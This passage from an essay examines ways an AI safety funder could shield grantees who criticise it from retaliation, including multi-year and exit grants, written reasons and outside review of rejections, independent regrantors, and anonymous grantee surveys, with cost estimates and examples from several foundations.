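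SB 53 gives grantees none of these protections. It also wouldn't have helped Calvin or Johnston against OpenAI's subpoenas, because they worked for nonprofits. A similar law for grantees would be harder to apply. A company that fires someone ends an arrangement that would otherwise have continued, and a court can ask why, but a grant usually ends on an agreed date, so a funder can retaliate by simply not renewing it.

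### Longer grants and guaranteed exits

A critic is safer if the funder has already committed the money. A grantee who publishes a criticism in the second month of a three-year grant has almost three years before her grant officer can act on any resentment, and by then he may have forgotten it or left. This works only if the funder can't freely cancel later payments, and it doesn't protect a grantee whose renewal is due next month.

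A funder that commits money for several years gives up the freedom to stop weak grants early. Suppose it gives ten groups $1 million a year each, and learns after the first year that two of them are doing poor work. With annual renewals it could drop those two, but if it has committed three years of money to all ten, it will spend another $4 million on them, about 13 percent of the $30 million total. AI safety also changes quickly, so even a competent group's plan may be out of date by the third year. The funder could limit the damage by listing events that would end a grant early, such as fraud or the departure of the group's leader, as long as the list didn't include the funder's loss of confidence in the group.

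Many AI safety grants are much shorter than this. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote that most grants in its program for people moving into the field lasted less than a year, with doctoral study the main exception, and that grantees knew they were unlikely to get a second one. One of the organization's critics had advised people considering such a move to negotiate for two or three years of money or find a backup funder. He also told them to largely discount staff members' assurances about future grants, including any guarantee of an *exit grant*, a last payment that gives a group time to find other support or close in an orderly way.

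An exit grant would be more dependable if the funder wrote it into the original agreement. The funder would have to pay every grantee it dropped, because if it could choose whom to pay, it could leave out its critics. A funder might give 100 grantees $1 million each a year. If it drops 20 of them every year and owes each of them six months' funding, exit grants will cost it $10 million a year, or 10 percent of its budget, and much of that will go to the groups it least wants to support. For the grantee in the earlier example, an exit grant that reduced her loss from 10 to 6 would lower the confidence she needed from 80 percent to about 67 percent.

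Funders make exit grants, but usually after deciding to leave. According to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, the MacArthur Foundation planned to give several years of final payments to groups it had supported longer when it wound down support, while ending some other grants outright. Open Philanthropy's *Precision Development Exit Grant* records a recommendation of $100,000 for a charity that had lost a recommendation when GiveWell discontinued the whole category. When Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, one commenter argued that a funder owes grantees more patience when it leaves a whole field, and compared this to the longer notice Americans expect in a mass layoff. These payments and notice periods help critics as well as other grantees, but critics can't count on them in advance.

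Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams could pay applicants they had investigated at length and then refused. The formula allowed up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each further hour, or up to $5,000 for 20 hours of reasonable work. But the policy took effect only at Open Philanthropy's discretion, so applicants who knew the formula still couldn't be sure of being paid.

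### Written reasons and outside review

A critic whose grant application is rejected could more easily question the decision if the funder gave her a reason. Suppose a grant officer writes that her training program costs too much per graduate. If he has just renewed a program that costs twice as much per graduate and produces similar graduates, she can ask him to explain the difference.

Explaining refusals takes staff time and invites arguments. Explaining 1,000 refusals at two hours each would take one employee about a year. A funder could reduce this to 100 hours by writing full reasons only for the 50 existing grantees whose grants it declined to renew. These grantees are also the people most likely to fear that they have offended the funder. Staff would have to be frank about people's weaknesses, and some applicants might prefer a vague letter.

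Giving applicants reasons for a rejection also makes an appeal possible. The Heritage Fund will reconsider an application if the applicant can show that staff misunderstood a significant part of it or ignored relevant information. An applicant can hardly show this without knowing what staff thought of the application.

Private foundations usually review complaints about grant decisions internally. The Vancouver Foundation's *Complaints Policy* (2025) sends them to the vice president in charge of grants, and a board committee can later review only the process. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Feedback and complaints* provides for a second review by a senior staff member, after which the complainant can approach a charity regulator. At the Henry Smith Foundation (2026), a decision stands if a fault in the process didn't affect it. That rule is sensible for a lost form, but a critic who had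 to show that resentment changed the outcome would be no better off than without a review. An AI safety funder could instead require its staff to show that they would have rejected her application even if she hadn't criticized the funder.

An outside reviewer could check for retaliation using the funder's own files. She could see whether an officer scored the critic's proposals lower after the essay appeared, or give several experts the critic's proposal and ten others with the names removed, then compare their rankings with the staff's. Suppose a scandal over retaliation would do a funder $10 million worth of harm. If outsiders detect one case in 100, the expected cost of each act of retaliation is only $100,000. If a reviewer detects one in four, it is $2.5 million, which gives an intolerant funder a real reason not to agree to the review.

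The funder would pay for the reviewer and for staff time, and would have to show her its confidential judgments about other grantees, but it wouldn't have to let her award grants. The Heritage Fund's independent reviewer can't reverse a funding decision, and even a judge can only ask the fund to reconsider. The fund usually publishes the reviewer's reports if the complainant agrees, and publication would be a substantial penalty for an AI safety funder that wanted to look tolerant. A nervous grantee might not trust a reviewer hired by the funder, such as the California foundation's compliance officer, who is the foundation's own outside lawyer, to be neutral.

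Donham wrote in *Gripes and Grievances* that nobody had filed a complaint under the complaints policy that her employer, the MetroWest Health Foundation, adopted in 2007. That doesn't necessarily mean the policy worked, because grantees might have been either content or afraid to complain. Donham had better evidence that they were content from an outside survey, in which the foundation scored higher than 97 percent of foundations on how comfortable grantees felt approaching it with a problem.

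### Independent regrantors

A funder can also give money to *regrantors*, people who decide for themselves which projects to support. A critic whose grant officer dislikes her can then ask someone else. If five regrantors each had an independent 20 percent chance of funding her, she would have a 67 percent chance of being funded by at least one. If all five shared a social circle and formed the same opinion of her, her chance would stay near 20 percent.

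One participant in a discussion of Open Philanthropy's grants thought this second outcome was likely by default, because the new regrantors would probably be people who already received its money. The funder could choose people in other cities and professions instead, but it would know less about how well they judged AI safety work. It would also have to accept grants it disliked, including some to its critics. Moskovitz felt responsible even for what grantees did with other people's money, so a donor like him might find such grants hard to accept. And if the funder reconsiders each regrantor's budget every year, the regrantors also have a reason to avoid annoying it. Giving them several years' money at once would help, but the funder would then be stuck with any who choose badly.

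### What anonymity can protect

Anonymous surveys are cheaper than any of these arrangements and don't limit which applicants the funder can turn down. Levine wrote in 2018 that Open Philanthropy ran its own survey, modeled roughly on the Grantee Perception Report, which the nonprofit Center for Effective Philanthropy conducts for many foundations. An outside organization can reassure grantees that program staff won't see their individual answers. The Ford Foundation has used the center's survey since 2008, according to *Learning from Grantee Feedback* (Athayde-Rizzaro and Rothenberg, 2024). The Gates Foundation's *Our commitment to grantees* says the foundation also gathers feedback through outside parties.

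A funder can publish survey results even when they are unwelcome. The Trump Foundation, an Israeli funder unconnected to the American president, posted the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Memo of Key Findings and Recommendations* (2022) on its own website. Its grantees and other partners had rated its impact on their field lower than other funders' grantees rated theirs, and grantees' ratings had fallen since 2020. Publishing this was moderately embarrassing for the foundation. A nervous grantee could also learn from such a report whether others shared her opinion, and if they did, she would be less conspicuous when repeating it.

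But averages can't explain why a particular grant was a mistake. The former foundation officer who thought people were intimidated by Open Philanthropy had found that even anonymous surveys didn't reveal what grantees really thought. It is hard to make a very specific criticism without revealing which grant it concerns and who wrote it. Suppose one of a funder's 40 grantees writes that an officer pushed her group to hire his former colleague in March. The officer will know who wrote it. If she writes only that officers sometimes interfere in hiring, she stays anonymous, but the funder learns almost nothing it can act on.

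A liaison can improve this bargain a little. A reader of Levine's post suggested one who would talk to the grantee and the funder separately before bringing them together. The liaison could hold the complaint about hiring until two other groups had made similar ones, then report all three without dates. Waiting would delay the report by months, and the funder would have to pay the liaison's salary. If nobody else made a similar complaint, the liaison would have to choose between exposing the grantee and leaving out the details.

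Anonymity also conflicts with the other protections. The MacArthur Foundation warns that anonymity may make it harder to investigate concerns or to protect the people who report them against retaliation. If an officer guesses that an applicant wrote an anonymous complaint and marks down her proposal, he can claim that he never knew, and she can't ask a reviewer to examine his motives without admitting that she wrote it.
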